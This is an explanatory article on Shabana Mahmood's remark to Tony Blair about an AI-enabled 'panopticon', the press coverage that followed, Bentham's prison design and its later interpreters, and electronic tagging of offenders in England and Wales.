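# Shabana Mahmood's "panopticon" remarks to Tony Blair and the reaction to them

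## What Mahmood said to Tony Blair and how it became news

On 10 December 2025 Shabana Mahmood, the UK Home Secretary, told the former prime minister Tony Blair that in her previous post, as justice secretary, she had wanted to use artificial intelligence to achieve what the philosopher Jeremy Bentham attempted with his panopticon. This was an eighteenth-century design for a building in which an unseen inspector could be watching any inmate at any moment. The main reports of the evening left the remark out. It became news when The Telegraph printed it on 18 January 2026, eight days before Mahmood published a plan to expand police use of AI and facial recognition. Critics took the remark as an admission that the state meant to watch everyone, and a minister told the House of Lords that the government had no such plan. The dispute often confused Mahmood's earlier aim for offenders with her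 current policy for the police and with surveillance of the whole population.

Mahmood, born in 1980, is a barrister who has been the Labour MP for Birmingham Ladywood since 2010. Wikipedia's *Shabana Mahmood* places her in Blue Labour, the more socially conservative strand of the party, and records that she became chair of Labour's governing body, the National Executive Committee, in September 2025. From July 2024 to September 2025 she ran the Ministry of Justice, which oversees courts, prisons and probation in England and Wales. She then moved to the Home Office, which handles policing, borders and domestic security, and was still home secretary in July 2026. Biometric Update's *UK Home Secretary pressed over delays to facial recognition legislation* reported that Keir Starmer was then staying on as caretaker prime minister.

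Those two jobs caused some of the later confusion. Naked Capitalism's *UK Home Secretary's Surprisingly Candid Admission* (2026), the blog post that compiled the most reaction to her remarks, described her as in charge of the police, the justice system and MI5, the domestic security service. But by December another minister was responsible for the courts, prisons and probation, so she could no longer carry out any plans she had for them.

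Mahmood's host was the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change (TBI). The World Economic Forum's *Tony Blair Institute for Global Change* describes it as a not-for-profit organisation that advises political leaders on strategy, policy and delivery, and on using technology in all three. Blair, prime minister from 1997 to 2007, is its executive chairman. The institute regularly promotes AI in government. Its *Global Events* lists a half-day gathering in New Delhi in February 2026 on how governments can turn AI into "measurable public value". Some critics thought the venue mattered as well as the remarks. Naked Capitalism named Larry Ellison, co-founder of the software company Oracle, as the institute's largest donor, and set Mahmood's words beside a clip in which he promoted AI-monitored body cameras that nobody can switch off and predicted that citizens "will be on their best behaviour".

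### The evening of 10 December

The institute held its Christmas party in the Old War Office building in Whitehall, now a Raffles hotel. George Eaton reported in *Why Tony Blair is watching Shabana Mahmood* (New Statesman, 2025) that the audience included ministers such as Pat McFadden, a New Labour veteran, and Blue Labour allies such as Jonathan Rutherford. David Maddox, the Independent's political editor, noted in *Tony Blair gives Shabana Mahmood stamp of approval amid Labour leadership speculation* that Starmer was entertaining political journalists across the road in Downing Street at the same time. Ryan Wain, the institute's political director, introduced Blair and Mahmood with a joke about the Labour leadership. Blair then interviewed Mahmood on stage for 23 minutes. Angela Rayner had been the institute's guest the year before.

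The longest account of their conversation is LabourList's *'No racist is going to make me feel I don't belong'*. Mahmood talked about her faith, her immigration reforms, giving up the law for politics, and the fights inside Labour under Jeremy Corbyn. She compared the Home Office to a field where "a hundred landmines are discovered everyday". Blair asked how she found time there for longer-term thinking. Drawing on both of her cabinet jobs, she said there was no point in just rescuing a system in crisis, and that a minister had to step back and ask what she would build if starting from scratch.

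Mahmood's answer about her "ultimate vision" for the justice system would fit at that point in the conversation, but this is a guess. LabourList, Eaton and Maddox don't say when in the 23 minutes she made the remark.

### The words and where they come from

Mahmood first said that AI could transform the whole field of law and order. "When I was in justice," she went on, "my ultimate vision for that part of the criminal justice system" had been to use AI and other technology to achieve "what Jeremy Bentham tried to do with his Panopticon". She explained what this meant: "the eyes of the state can be on you at all times".

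She went straight on to her present job, saying that "similarly, in the world of policing", the government had already been rolling out live facial recognition, software that compares the faces of people passing a camera with a list of wanted or monitored people. But she saw "big space" to use AI and technology "to get ahead of the criminals, frankly, which is what we're trying to do".

This wording comes from The Telegraph. Naked Capitalism quoted the newspaper's passage at length, and a post on the Libertarian Alliance's website, *Shabana Mahmood and the Last Argument of Power* (2026), gives the same source. Neither cites a recording or transcript from the institute. The quotation appears almost word for word in about a dozen places, but together they amount to one independent source.

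There is little reason to doubt that Mahmood said it. The Labour peer Shami Chakrabarti, a former director of the civil liberties group Liberty, told the House of Lords that she had first taken the quotation for "fake news". Lord Katz replied for the government. His answer, as reported in Scottish Legal News' *Home secretary dreams of AI-powered 'panopticon'*, addressed what the government intended and did not deny that Mahmood had said the words.

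The gist of the conversation is more certain than its exact wording. Where LabourList and Maddox quote the same moments, they differ slightly. LabourList has "It's a numbers game, is politics", while Maddox has "It's a numbers game, it's politics". In LabourList's version parties are "coalitions of people itself", and in Maddox's "the party is a coalition of people". Reporters tidy speech, and these differences are minor. But the argument about the panopticon remark depends on equally small words, "that", "you" and "similarly", which come from a single report.

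### Reading the passage closely

As printed, Mahmood's sentence about Bentham describes what she had wanted for courts, prisons and probation as justice secretary, not what the Home Office would do next. "When I was in justice" and the past tense place the aim in her fourteen months running the Ministry of Justice. "That part of the criminal justice system" limits it to the ministry's share of the system, not the rest, and especially not the police.

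A natural further reading is that she was talking about offenders. The ministry ran the prisons and supervised people after release, and most people associate Bentham's design with a prison. Her most similar policy also concerned offenders. The Telegraph recalled, in passages reproduced by Naked Capitalism, that as justice secretary she had proposed a major expansion of GPS tagging to create "virtual prisons" for people serving their punishment in the community. Tags that report their wearers' locations are about as close as existing technology comes to her phrase about the eyes of the state.

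Still, she did not say "offenders". The ministry's part of the system includes courts, which deal with witnesses, victims and defendants who have not been convicted, and prisons, which hold some people awaiting trial. It is unclear from her sentence whether she meant the state to watch any of them. "That part" may also have referred to something she had just said, which would have narrowed or widened the limit, but the extract in Naked Capitalism begins too late to show this.

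The word "you" in Mahmood's remark can also be read in two ways. English speakers use it for anyone in the situation under discussion, as when a prison governor tells a visitor "you get an hour in the yard". Read that way, Mahmood's "you" means offenders, because her previous sentence was about them. But that sentence is easily left out. When the words about the eyes of the state are quoted alone, nothing in them refers to offenders, and "you" becomes whoever is reading.

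Mahmood said that the eyes "can be" on you at all times, which is weaker than saying that they are. Her wording fits Bentham's design, in which the inspector could not look into every cell at once and relied on inmates being unable to tell when he was looking. It is less helpful for working out what she had in mind for the ministry. "Can be" would cover both a tag that logs every movement for an officer to consult later and a camera that runs day and night with software judging what it records, and these would be very different to live under.

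The word "similarly" does the most to widen the scope of the panopticon remark, because it links the panopticon to policing without stating what the two have in common. Mahmood's opening claim was that AI could change the whole field of law and order, and the justice ministry and the police were her two examples, so "similarly" may mean only that the technology is useful in both. It may also mean that the police should share the aim of being able to have their eyes on "you" at any time. The grammar allows either reading. Her example of live facial recognition supports the second, since the cameras scan everyone who walks past, whether or not they are wanted by the police. But she named "the criminals" as the target, and someone announcing a plan to watch the public would hardly have needed that word.

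Even "get ahead of the criminals" is less clear than the coverage suggested. It could mean acting before offences take place, which the software in the Telegraph's report would help the police to do, but it could just as well mean having better tools than criminals have. Maddox reported that in the same conversation, while talking about people-smuggling gangs, Mahmood told Blair that organised criminals were "highly enterprising people" who "move really fast".

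Mahmood did not say which people the vision covered, which machines would do the watching, or whether a person or a program would look at the results. She also did not say how long the watching would last, what legal limits would apply, or whether she still held the vision in December, three months after leaving the department it was for. A "vision" mentioned in conversation at a party may never have reached the stage at which officials would have had to ask her about these details.

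### From December to January

The reports that came out of the party focused on other subjects. Eaton's piece of 11 December covered Mahmood's political philosophy, her faith, her constituency and a possible cut in the number of police forces in England and Wales from 43 to 12. Maddox led with Blair's praise of her as a possible Labour leader. *Everyone can see Shabana Mahmood is the heir to Blair. Even Tony* (Rentoul, 2025), in the same newspaper, also discussed the leadership, and Eastern Eye's *Shabana Mahmood says religion drives her public service* concentrated on her belief in God. LabourList came closest to the subject, reporting her hint that anyone who wanted a sense of the direction of the coming policing white paper (a government statement of planned policy) should look at her record. Eaton, Maddox and LabourList do not mention the panopticon or AI.

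The remark seems to have been overlooked because the audience was thinking about the Labour leadership, as Wain's joke shows, although some people later found the lack of attention suspicious. Starmer's position was weak, Mahmood was seen as a possible successor, and a former Labour prime minister was praising her in front of a room full of ministers. Her reference to an eighteenth-century philosopher was easy to miss in an answer about a department she had already left, and much of the political press was across the road with Starmer.

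By the middle of January, the white paper was about to appear, and journalists wanted to know what it would contain. On 18 January, thirty-nine days after the party, The Telegraph reported on police plans for AI. According to *Shabana Mahmood and the Last Argument of Power*, its headlines likened the plans to *Minority Report*, the 2002 film in which police arrest people for crimes they have not yet committed. In that context, Mahmood's panopticon remark now looked like a clue to coming policy. In the lines that Naked Capitalism copied, the newspaper did distinguish what she had proposed "as justice secretary" from what she had announced "since moving to the Home Office".

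News coverage kept this distinction for about a day. The National, a Scottish newspaper, reported the remarks on 19 January, and that afternoon the broadcaster GB News published *Police chiefs could trial 'Minority Report policing' to identify and catch criminals* (McCaffrey, 2026). The article gave Mahmood's quotation in full, including "When I was in justice". But it also said the white paper would expand AI to keep the state's eyes on offenders constantly, and a line beneath the headline put her aim in the present tense. It therefore presented her ambition for the justice ministry as the purpose of a police reform paper that nobody outside government had yet read.

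Two days later, UnHerd (2026) described the panopticon as part of Mahmood's vision for keeping an eye on criminals "and by extension the general public". The extension to the general public was the magazine's inference, not Mahmood's. Scottish Legal News was more careful, writing that she "appeared to suggest" that the idea could extend to society at large.

As the quotation spread, some outlets cut the phrases that limited it. Naked Capitalism printed the complete passage in the body of its post, but the version at the top replaces "for that part of the criminal justice system" with an ellipsis. On 22 January, Liberal England's *Shabana Mahmood shares her vision of total state surveillance* (2026) kept that phrase but began the quotation after "When I was in justice", which makes a past aim read more like a current one. Scoop's *Artificial Intelligence, Crime And Prisons*, from New Zealand,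 made the same cut. openDemocracy's *The AI Panopticon*, introducing an interview with the head of the digital rights organisation Open Rights Group, removed both phrases and attributed the rest to "UK Home Secretary Shabana Mahmood". Readers could not tell from that version that the remark concerned courts, prisons and probation, or that it described a job she no longer held.

*Britain's Big Brother state is already here*, by Jonathan Cook, also gets the date wrong, saying that Mahmood set out her ambition "in a speech in January". She made the remark in December while answering questions at a party, not in a speech. GB News and UnHerd both correctly wrote "last month", and The Spectator Australia placed the remark at the think tank's "Christmas do". The mistake is understandable, since nearly everybody learned of the remark in January, but a speech that month would suggest that she was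 presenting the police white paper. The white paper was published nearly seven weeks after the party, on 26 January, a date that Lord Katz (2026) confirms in *Crime and Policing Bill*, a letter to another peer.

### Did the press ignore it?

Several people who wrote about the remark complained that almost nobody else had. Naked Capitalism said The Telegraph was the only mainstream newspaper, apart from The National, to cover the story. It quoted a 22 January post by Cook, who found it "simply astonishing" how little attention the media were paying. The blog treated the lack of coverage as deliberate.

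The remark was widely reported, which contradicts any claim that the media suppressed it. By the day of Cook's post, GB News and UnHerd had already published, and the quotation was circulating widely enough on social media for Chakrabarti to come across it. Scottish Legal News reported it to a professional readership. It also appeared in The Critic's *Big Sister is watching you?* and The Spectator Australia, which have conservative readers, and in openDemocracy, which has readers on the left. Other outlets picked up the Telegraph's wider story about police AI, including The Spectator Australia in *The police won't be allowed to use AI to solve crimes* (2026), published on 21 January.

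The narrower complaint, about newspapers, is better supported. None of those outlets is a daily newspaper. Most are opinion magazines and blogs, which commented on a quotation The Telegraph had already published. GB News and Scottish Legal News wrote news reports, but neither added anything from the evening itself, such as the question Blair had asked or what Mahmood said next. Many writers treated the remark as a historic admission, but there was very little reporting on it.

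## Bentham's panopticon and what later writers made of it

Most of Mahmood's critics used "panopticon" to mean a state that watches everybody, a sense that dates only from the 1970s. Bentham (1748–1832), a law reformer and the founder of utilitarianism, coined the word to name a building. He described the design in letters from Russia in 1787 and published them in 1791 as *Panopticon; or the Inspection-House*. His plan was less brutal than the reports of January 2026 suggested, but he meant it for many people besides convicts.

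### The building

Bentham put the cells in a ring and the inspector's lodge in the middle, with an empty space between them. Each cell had a large window in the outer wall and a light iron grating on the inner side. Daylight from the window crossed the cell, so the prisoner stood out against it when seen from the lodge. At night, lamps with reflectors on the outside of the lodge would light the cells. The walls between the cells extended a few feet past the gratings to stop prisoners from seeing one another. In Bentham's worked example, the building was 100 feet across and had 48 cells on each floor, and four floors would hold 192 people.

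Hiding the inspector was harder. Blinds covered the lodge windows, but the lodge had windows all round, so light could pass straight through and a prisoner might still have seen his silhouette. Bentham therefore divided the lodge into quarters with thin partitions, and staggered the gaps in them to block the light. A tin tube ran from each cell to the lodge, so the inspector could talk to one prisoner without the others knowing he was busy.

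Bentham explained the reasoning behind this in his first letter. Ideally, he wrote, somebody would watch each prisoner at every instant. Since that was impossible, the next best thing was for each prisoner to have reason to believe at every instant that he was being watched, and no way to find out otherwise. The blind hides the inspector, so prisoners can't tell when his back is turned and it is safe to break a rule. A prisoner who wants to avoid punishment therefore has to behave all the time.

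The scheme requires every cell to be visible at all times, but the inspector need not be looking into any particular one. Blamires, in *Panopticism and Recidivism*, concludes that the gaoler could leave the lodge altogether without making the system less effective.

Bentham himself was more cautious. In his fifth letter he called the feeling of being watched perhaps the most important point, but he also wanted each man to be actually watched for as much of the time as possible. He thought prisoners would test the inspection. A man who got away with a small offence would try a larger one, and would soon learn "the difference between a loose inspection and a strict one". An empty lodge would work only until the prisoners found out, so Bentham proposed housing the inspector's family there, the larger the better. With little else to look at, they would watch the prisoners for entertainment, and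 the prison would have to pay only one of them.

### The brother, the contractor and the visitors

The idea came from Bentham's younger brother Samuel, an engineer who managed workshops at Krichev for the Russian prince Grigory Potemkin. In *Samuel Bentham's Panopticon*, Steadman (2012) quotes Jeremy's admission that he had been "obliged to go a-begging to my brother". Samuel wanted a building in which one manager could supervise a large and inexperienced workforce. Steadman cites the historian Simon Werrett, who thinks Samuel was as worried about the British craftsmen he had brought over as about the Russian peasants.

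Samuel's circular workshop at Krichev was never built, though Naked Capitalism repeats an account in which he sat at a desk in the middle of a working factory with his men in a circle around him. War with the Ottoman Empire broke out in 1787, Potemkin sold the estate, and Samuel left to fight. Twenty years later he tried the idea again with a School of Arts in St Petersburg, which burned down in 1818. Its inspector could raise and lower himself through the centre of the building in a chair on a counterweight.

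The first people the Benthams meant to put under inspection were workers, who had committed no crime. Jeremy saw at once that the plan would suit prisons, and on his title page he also proposed it for workhouses, factories, hospitals, "mad-houses" and schools.

Bentham planned for a private contractor to run the prison, live off the prisoners' labour and keep the post for life unless somebody proved misconduct against him. He intended to be that contractor. He believed that salaried officials had no reason to work hard, whereas a man who kept the profits would have one. He also knew that such a man might abuse the prisoners, and Davie notes in *The glass lantern shattered* that Bentham described the contractor, if left to himself, as "the cruellest of vampires".

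Bentham proposed to restrain the prison's contractor with financial penalties and publicity. The contractor would pay £50 for every escape, up to £25 when a former prisoner was convicted again, and a further sum for every prisoner who died. He would also have to publish his accounts on oath, including details of how he managed the prison.

Bentham expected the prison to cost the public very little. Its walls could be thin, since no one could spend hours digging through them unobserved, and a small staff could watch a large number of inmates. He also promised that the prison would reform them. Nobody would have to work, but those who refused would sit alone with bad bread and water, while those who worked would keep a share of the profits, a quarter in one version. He ruled out irons and flogging but kept gags, straitjackets and a punishment diet. He expected obedience to begin as a pretence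 and turn into a habit: "Men become at length what they are forced to seem to be."

Bentham was much less generous about releasing prisoners. As Blamires explains, a prisoner who had served his sentence could leave only by joining the armed forces or by finding someone, usually an employer, to stand bail for him. Anyone who could do neither would move to a second, milder panopticon, possibly for life.

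Bentham wanted the inspector watched too. From the lodge the head keeper could see his own staff as well as the prisoners, which Bentham offered as an answer to the question of who guards the guards. Magistrates could see the whole prison in a quarter of an hour. The prison would also be open to the public, whom he called "the great open committee of the tribunal of the world". He did not care whether visitors came out of concern for a relative or out of idle curiosity.

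This was probably too hopeful. Davie cites the historian Gertrude Himmelfarb's worry that the prison might have competed with London's asylums as a spectacle, and adds that some visitors might have enjoyed seeing prisoners ill-treated. But the plan needed public access, because without it Bentham had no good answer to the objection that he was handing a thousand people over to a man who profited from them.

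### Twenty years of negotiation

Bentham sent the scheme to the prime minister, William Pitt, in 1791, and ministers were encouraging. An Act of 1794 gave the Treasury power to contract for a profit-making prison but did not require it to buy the site Bentham wanted, at Battersea Rise. According to Philip Schofield's preface to the fifth volume of *The Correspondence of Jeremy Bentham*, Earl Spencer, who owned the land, did not want to give it up for a prison, and the Treasury would not act against his wishes. Landowners at Woolwich also turned Bentham down. He eventually acquired marshy ground at Millbank, beside the Thames, with £12,000 of public money. Schofield dates the purchase to 1798 and Davie to 1799.

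By then the government had less need of Bentham because it had been shipping convicts to New South Wales since the late 1780s. Davie finds no real political will to replace transportation for a generation afterwards. Pitt resigned in 1801, and in 1803 his successor's government decided not to proceed with the panopticon.

The project had one more chance in 1811, when the House of Commons set up a committee on penitentiaries under George Holford, an MP with a rival plan. The committee questioned Bentham twice and decided against him on 31 May. An Act of April 1812 provided for a different prison and for compensation to Bentham. He went on lobbying until February 1813, when he learned that the home secretary, Lord Sidmouth, would not overrule the committee. He billed the government £700,000 for his time, according to the New Statesman, and received £23,779. Davie dates the payment to October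 1823, which looks like a misprint for 1813.

Builders had meanwhile started work on his site. According to *Millbank Penitentiary, Westminster, London*, the new prison was expected to cost about £300,000, and wet ground delayed its opening until 1816.

### Was it too cruel?

In January 2026 UnHerd wrote that the panopticon had been "deemed too cruel for convicted criminals", even by nineteenth-century standards. Naked Capitalism repeated a similar claim from a social media post. Neither names anyone who rejected the plan as too cruel, and the Holford committee gave other reasons for rejecting it.

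The committee's main objection was to the contractor. The law would not specify how he ran the prison, he could appoint and dismiss all the staff, and his income would depend on how much work he got out of the inmates. The committee thought such a man would neglect the inmates' religious instruction and moral improvement. Blamires argues that its members, who followed the prison reformer John Howard, found the plan too traditional. Existing gaols had management for profit, sightseers and shared cells, and the members blamed these for the gaols' poor state.

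Bentham's plan was the gentler of the two in its treatment of isolation. The committee's witnesses favoured keeping prisoners apart. Bentham had once shared this view, but by 1791 he had decided that solitary confinement allowed punishment of a "barbarous perfection", and he proposed putting two or three people in a cell. Blamires describes constant inspection, the feature a modern reader is likely to find cruel, as part of the reformers' own creed.

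The claim has a little truth in it. John Becher, a magistrate, told the committee to imagine a thousand convicts in six rows of cages like those for wild beasts. Members asked what would stop the contractor from overworking his prisoners. The reformers also thought it wrong to expose inmates to the mockery of visitors. That objection comes closest to a complaint about being watched, but it was about visitors, and no one seems to have objected to the hidden inspector.

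### Prisons on similar lines

Steadman counts barely a dozen true examples of Bentham's panopticon built in two centuries, including three domed prisons in the Netherlands and the round cell blocks at Stateville in Illinois, which date from 1916 to 1924. Stateville's planners wanted eight of these blocks but got four, and the authorities soon demolished three of them as unusable. Guards could see every cell from the tower, but the inmates could also see out. One of them, Paul Warren, recalled that "the cons know all the time where the screw is". This removed the uncertainty about being watched that was supposed to make the design work.

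Pentonville in London, which opened in 1842, and some 300 prisons like it solved the problem by abandoning the round plan. Straight wings ran out from a central hall, each cell had a solid door, and guards looked in through a peephole that the prisoner could not see out of. An officer at the centre watched the guards. Steadman thinks these prisons achieved the one-way vision that Bentham's drawings could not.

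Presidio Modelo in Cuba, a group of round cell blocks that is now a museum, comes up most often in popular accounts. Designing Buildings calls it perhaps the closest example to a panopticon. Naked Capitalism says the authorities abandoned it because the corruption and cruelty there were so bad, and treats this as evidence against Bentham's idea. But the blog offers nothing to show that the layout was to blame, and plenty of rectangular prisons have also been corrupt and cruel. We also can't tell from the building's shape whether Presidio Modelo had the published accounts, fines or open doors that Bentham relied on to prevent abuse.

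### Foucault and his critics

Blamires writes that for 150 years hardly anyone apart from prison specialists and students of Bentham thought much about the panopticon. The French philosopher Michel Foucault made it famous in *Discipline and Punish* (1975), a history of how Western states moved from attacking the bodies of criminals to training their minds.

Foucault took the panopticon as the clearest example of the newer method. Anyone in the tower could see everyone in the ring without being seen. Power in the building was visible, because the prisoner always had the tower in front of him, and unverifiable, because he could never check whether anyone was in it. He therefore policed himself, and it hardly mattered who was in the tower. Foucault found the same arrangement in schools, factories and hospitals, and concluded that modern society as a whole had come to work rather like a prison.

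This is the panopticon people had in mind in January 2026. UnHerd cited Foucault by name. *Labour, Blair, and the Return of the Panopticon*, a response from the Scottish think tank Common Weal, said Mahmood's remark was alarming because, as Foucault had seen, the principle could be applied anywhere.

Bentham scholars have mostly been unimpressed by Foucault's account. Janet Semple, who wrote the first book-length study of the prison scheme, answered him in a 1992 article subtitled "A Defence of Panopticism". Davie quotes her complaint that Foucault "did not pay Bentham the compliment of serious study" and turned a detailed proposal into a diagram. She wrote that Foucault did not even make clear that Bentham's prison was never built. Semple did not deny that the plan was oppressive, but she thought it could also be a utopia, since Bentham sincerely expected his prisoners to give up drink and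 idleness and live better lives. In *Foucault's Bentham*, Safaei (2020) blames Foucault for an academic fixation on just one of Bentham's many penal schemes.

Semple's criticism is hard to answer on historical grounds. Davie adds that when British prisons adopted this sort of surveillance, decades after Bentham's death, inmates refused to become as docile as Foucault's model requires. Schofield, another Bentham scholar, partly defends Foucault on the grounds that he was trying to understand the modern state and was not concerned with Bentham's intentions.

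Bentham's own plans, though, support Foucault on the spread of the idea beyond prisons. Between 1796 and 1798 Bentham worked on a national network of 250 panopticon workhouses, run by a joint-stock company and each holding up to 2,000 paupers. The network would have put as many as half a million people under inspection for being poor. Mahmood's reference to "what Jeremy Bentham tried to do" does not show whether she was thinking only of offenders, because Bentham's plans also covered paupers.

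### From panopticon to panspectron

Some writers think that computers have made Bentham's building the wrong comparison. The Critic prefers "panspectron", a word that the philosopher Manuel DeLanda coined in *War in the Age of Intelligent Machines* (1991). Bentham's inspector picks a cell and looks into it. A panspectron collects information about everybody at once, so no one has to decide in advance whom to watch, and computers then pick out whatever is relevant to the task.

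Digital monitoring covers many different systems, and how far each resembles Bentham's prison depends on four things.

Bentham's panopticon depended on prisoners knowing that they might be watched, since an inspector they had never heard of could not deter them. An offender with an electronic ankle tag also knows that he is being monitored, but a person whose face a camera scans in a crowd may not. The Critic points out that people who are unaware of surveillance are much less likely to change how they behave. Covert monitoring can help the police find someone, but it cannot produce the self-discipline Bentham wanted.

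The second is whether the system keeps a record. Bentham's inspector had only his eyes and his speaking tubes, and he could not go back to look at something he had missed. Where a system stores locations or images, an officer can look weeks later, or leave the looking to software that runs without a break. A prisoner in the panopticon could hope that the inspector had been facing the other way, but a complete record makes that hope much weaker and brings being visible closer to being watched. A record can also serve purposes that nobody had in mind when the system collected it. These effects depend on what the system stores and when it deletes it, so two cameras that look identical from the street can have very different effects.

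Bentham's design covered only people inside its walls, and someone had to send them there. He applied his principle to a space "not too large to be covered or commanded by buildings", though he did imagine linking several panopticons with covered galleries to take in more ground. A tag partly keeps this limit because it follows one person whom the authorities have chosen, which makes it closer to Bentham's prison than a street camera that captures everyone who walks past. If the camera feeds a searchable store, it is closer to DeLanda's panspectron.

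Common Weal says that panoptic power depends on one-way visibility, in which the state can see citizens but they cannot see it, and recommends "sousveillance", in which citizens record officials. This describes Foucault's tower fairly well but fits Bentham's prison less well, because any member of the public could have walked in and seen what the inspector saw. The public cannot walk into a police database and see whom an officer is searching for. Software can log every search, which would give a supervisor a better view of the staff than Bentham's head keeper would have had, but outsiders learn nothing from the log unless someone lets them read it. The Holford committee had little confidence in casual visitors and wanted disinterested inspectors with the authority to hold a governor to account. Digital monitoring leaves little alternative to such inspectors, since a casual visitor would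 have almost nothing to see.

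## Watching offenders: tags, remote checks and AI in prisons and probation

Electronic tagging now has the disinterested inspectors that the Holford committee wanted. In 2026 Parliament's spending watchdog and two criminal justice inspectorates examined tagging in England and Wales. They found that the authorities could follow some people on a map day and night, but often fitted tags late and had too few staff to respond when somebody broke the rules.

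### Prison places and the "virtual prison"

A shortage of prison places drove the plans for more tagging. The government says it inherited a prison system "on the brink of collapse" and that inaction would have forced the police "to halt arrests", according to a Sky News report carried by Black Country Radio, *Police to reduce enforcement of minor tag breaches* (2026). From September 2024, two months after Mahmood took over the ministry, many prisoners were released after serving 40 per cent of their sentence instead of half. There had been 48,931 releases under that scheme by October 2025, according to *Electronic monitoring* (2026) by the National Audit Office, the spending watchdog.

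In September 2025, the month Mahmood moved to the Home Office, the Ministry of Justice announced reforms to keep more offenders out of prison. It estimated that these would put up to 22,000 more people on tags each year from 2027. About 13,000 of them would be leaving prison, 8,000 on court bail and 1,000 serving community sentences. The government allocated up to £175 million to the expansion over three years, including £21 million to buy tags. Parliament passed the reforms as the Sentencing Act in January 2026.

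The 22,000 figure is the best guide to how large Mahmood's "virtual prisons" might become, but it includes everyone who would pass through them in a year. Far fewer would wear a tag on any one day, because many would wear it only briefly. Under the Act's "earned progression" scheme, due to start in September 2026, many prisoners leave after a third of their sentence and wear a tag until the 40 per cent point, which is about ten weeks on a three-year sentence. People convicted of more serious sexual or violent offences leave halfway through and wear a tag until the 67 per cent point, which is about a year on a six-year sentence. The ministry exempts anyone who would wear the tag for less than 30 days and anyone for whom it is unsuitable, such as people with nowhere to live.

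The growth in tagging began under the Conservatives, before Mahmood took charge. HM Prison and Probation Service (HMPPS), the agency that runs prisons and supervises offenders, started an expansion programme in January 2021, when about 13,400 people wore tags. *8,000 people on tags* (Webster, 2022) reported that a year later probation inspectors still thought staff used tags too little and lacked a clear reason for using them. The Conservative government promised to reach 25,000 by 2025, and HMPPS passed that number under Mahmood by June 2025, though it had changed how it counted.

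In October 2024, three months after Mahmood became justice secretary, experts met to discuss the more ambitious idea of confining people by technology. Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, chaired the meeting, which considered whether new technology could make "community-based custody" work and how the public might react. Community-based custody sounds very like a virtual prison. The Government Office for Science published the notes as *Emerging technologies for offender rehabilitation* (2026), with a warning that they were not government policy.

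The experts were lukewarm, finding mixed evidence that tags and risk-assessment tools changed offenders' behaviour. They advised the government to decide what it wanted to achieve before choosing any technology. They favoured the approach of Sweden, Denmark and the Netherlands, which use technology sparingly and mainly to help probation staff. They saw good evidence for apps and chatbots that offer help with, for instance, addiction, provided these support an offender's relationship with a probation officer rather than replace it.

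### What each device records

The simplest tag enforces a curfew. The wearer has a radio device on his ankle and a base unit at home, which alert a monitoring centre if he goes out during set hours. An alert doesn't always mean misconduct, since he may have gone to hospital or stepped just outside the boundary of his home. Outside curfew hours he can go where he likes, and the tag doesn't track him. Solicitor News' *Electronic tagging numbers drop after data clean-up reveals expired monitoring orders* (2026) reports that 8,241 people had curfew devices in June 2026.

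A GPS tag records where the wearer goes all day, and 16,034 people had one in June 2026. Officials can use it to enforce a curfew or to get an alert when the wearer enters a forbidden area, such as the streets around a victim's home. But the wearer has to keep it charged, and officials get no location if the battery runs out. In 19 police force areas, software also compares the movements of people convicted of burglary, theft or robbery with the places where such crimes have occurred. The police can use this to rule suspects out, which led to 16,000 fewer arrests, according to an estimate cited by the National Audit Office (NAO).

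Alcohol tags measure alcohol in the wearer's sweat. A court can ban someone from drinking for up to 120 days after an alcohol-related offence, and probation staff can monitor drinking by some people who have left prison. In June 2026 these devices recorded neither drinking nor tampering on 98.3 per cent of the days people wore them. With about 5,100 wearers, that means nearly 90 people set off an alert on an average day. The 98.3 per cent figure excludes any days on which someone should have been wearing a device but wasn't.

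Some people on immigration bail carry a device instead of wearing one, and confirm their identity at intervals with a biometric check. This is much less intrusive than a GPS ankle tag, but it relies on the person keeping the device with them. HMPPS uses these devices only in immigration cases. The Home Office orders the monitoring in those cases and responds to breaches, so Mahmood remained responsible for some tagged people after she left the justice ministry.

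According to the Ministry of Justice's latest *Electronic monitoring caseload* figures, 27,496 people were being monitored on 30 September 2026, about 5 per cent more than a year earlier. Of these, 10,290 had left prison, 9,060 were on court bail, 4,041 were on immigration bail and 4,003 had received a monitoring requirement as part of a court sentence. The other 102 were in a high-risk group. Nearly half were therefore on bail, and their tags were not part of a punishment. Even if Mahmood was thinking only of offenders, the system she ran also monitored thousands of people awaiting trial.

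The total had been higher in April, at 28,847. Some of the later fall came in June, when officials closed expired orders that were still listed as active on the contractor's database. The September figure shows no jump from the new release scheme, but it may be too early to show one.

### From an alert to a response

Serco, a private company, fits the tags and runs the 24-hour monitoring centre. Another company, Allied Universal, supplies the equipment. Serco's staff have to review every alert and decide whether to report a breach. They report people on court bail to the police, and people serving community sentences or released from prison to probation officers. The police or probation officers then decide whether to ignore the breach, give a warning, change the conditions or try to send the person to prison.

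Serco's contract gives it up to 53 hours to send officials the details of a curfew breach. The limit depends on when the breach happens, because the contract divides time into monitoring days that start at 7am. If someone breaks a curfew just after 7am on Monday, Serco has until 10am on Tuesday to notify officials and until noon on Wednesday to send the details. For a breach at the end of the monitoring day, the limit for sending the details is 29 hours. In practice, Serco took 20 hours on average in February 2026. But some of the officials the auditors interviewed had assumed that a breach would bring an immediate response.

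The police have no target time for responding to a breach, and probation guidance mostly leaves the timing open, although office staff should remind an officer after five days if no outcome is recorded. The NAO could not find out how quickly officials respond, or how many breaches lead to any penalty, because HMPPS does not routinely collect the figures.

A review for the ministry estimated that there were between 530,000 and 3 million alerts a year, a range wide enough to show how little the ministry knows about its own system. Between 10 and 50 per cent of alerts lead to a detailed breach report. Officials record an outcome for 20 to 27 per cent of those reports, and nearly half of the recorded outcomes are "no further action". So for every 100 alerts, records show officials acting on roughly one to seven. Many of the others were probably trivial, and software errors caused 3 to 10 per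 cent of all alerts. But auditors visiting a police force saw officers handle serious and minor breaches in much the same way, so minor breaches took up time that officers needed for serious ones.

### People without working tags

The tagging service was at its worst while Mahmood was justice secretary. Serco had taken over the monitoring contract in May 2024, two months before she took office, and inherited a backlog of 1,200 visits to fit, check or remove tags. By October, after the first early releases, the backlog had grown to 7,000. Serco cleared most of it by the end of November, but in most months up to July 2025 it sent fewer than half of its breach notifications within the time its full contract would later require. HMPPS charged Serco the maximum penalties the contract allowed.

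Serco then improved, and in March 2026 it met every target in its contract. But it meets the main target for adults if, in 95 per cent of cases, it makes two attempts to fit a tag by midnight on the day after it receives the order, even if both attempts fail. In February 2026 it met that target but fitted tags to only 62 per cent of the people it visited. This is not all Serco's fault, since some people are out or refuse the tag, and courts and other agencies send some orders late or with the wrong address. HMPPS estimates that about one order in four contains an error.

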